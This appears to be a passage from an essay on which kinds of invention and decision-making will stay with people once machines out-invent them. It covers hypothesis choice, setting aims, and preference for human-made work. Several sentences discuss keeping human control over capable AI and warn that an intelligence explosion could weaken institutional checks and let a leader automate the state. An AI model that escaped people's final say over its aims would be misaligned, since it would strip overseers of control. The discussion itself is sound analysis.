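People need limits like these as long as they cannot tell whether a more capable machine is safe. But Altman and Brockman also value human control for its own sake, so they might want limits even on a machine that everyone knew to be safe.

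### Deciding what is worth having

Someone has to choose what an invention is for. Jones argues that however fast computers become, people must also decide which hypothesis to test. But when a biologist wants to cure a disease, choosing a hypothesis means predicting which one is most likely to lead to a cure. AI systems already beat experts at some predictions of this kind, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that they are sometimes also better at judging which next steps in a project are worth taking. People's advantage in choosing hypotheses therefore looks temporary, though it may last longer in fields where results take years and AI has few examples to learn from.

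People would still have to choose which diseases to cure. Suppose a government can pay for either a cure for an illness that kills a thousand children a year or a treatment for chronic pain that affects a million adults. A machine could estimate the costs and chances of success better than any official, but even perfect estimates would not settle how much a child's life is worth compared with relief from pain.

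A machine could learn people's values from surveys and behavior, and predict what they would choose after careful thought. People would then supply the values without making each decision. Some philosophers also hold that certain things are worth having whether or not anyone wants them, in which case a machine that thinks better than any human might know more about them. But if people could not reject the machine's conclusions, they would have given up the control that Good's condition was meant to secure. To keep that control, they would need the final say over aims.

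Meeting this need could take very little work. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could direct AI towards treatments for neglected diseases through prizes, tax incentives, shares of computing power, or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. In each case people set the aim and pay for it, and machines could do all the inventing.

There might also be very few people setting the aims. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could weaken the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. A leader who had automated the main functions of the state would need fewer people to cooperate.

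Good's claim allows people to go on choosing aims forever, because choosing an aim is not an invention. Getting a machine to adopt the chosen aim does require invention, so the problem of aims leads back to the problem of control.

### Inventing by preference

People also keep doing things that machines do better. Chess programs have been able to beat the best human players since the late 1990s, and people still play and look for new moves. Some mathematicians will probably look for a short proof of the Riemann hypothesis because they want to understand why it is true. A machine could find and explain that proof, but it could not understand the proof for them. Understanding for oneself is a preference in mathematics but closer to a need in AI safety, because people who do not understand a method for controlling AI have to trust whoever recommends it.

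Some buyers also want things because a person made them, and no machine can supply that. This preference would probably protect performers and carers more than inventors. A concert needs its musicians every night, but a drug works the same way whoever discovered it, so few patients would refuse one that a machine had found. Demand for human ideas is likely to last longest in fields such as fiction, fashion and cooking, where buyers care who had the idea.

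Demand for ideas that come from people would make human work necessary only for as long as buyers kept that preference and could tell which ideas were human. People who sell such ideas may need the work to earn a living, but a rich society could provide them with an income in other ways.
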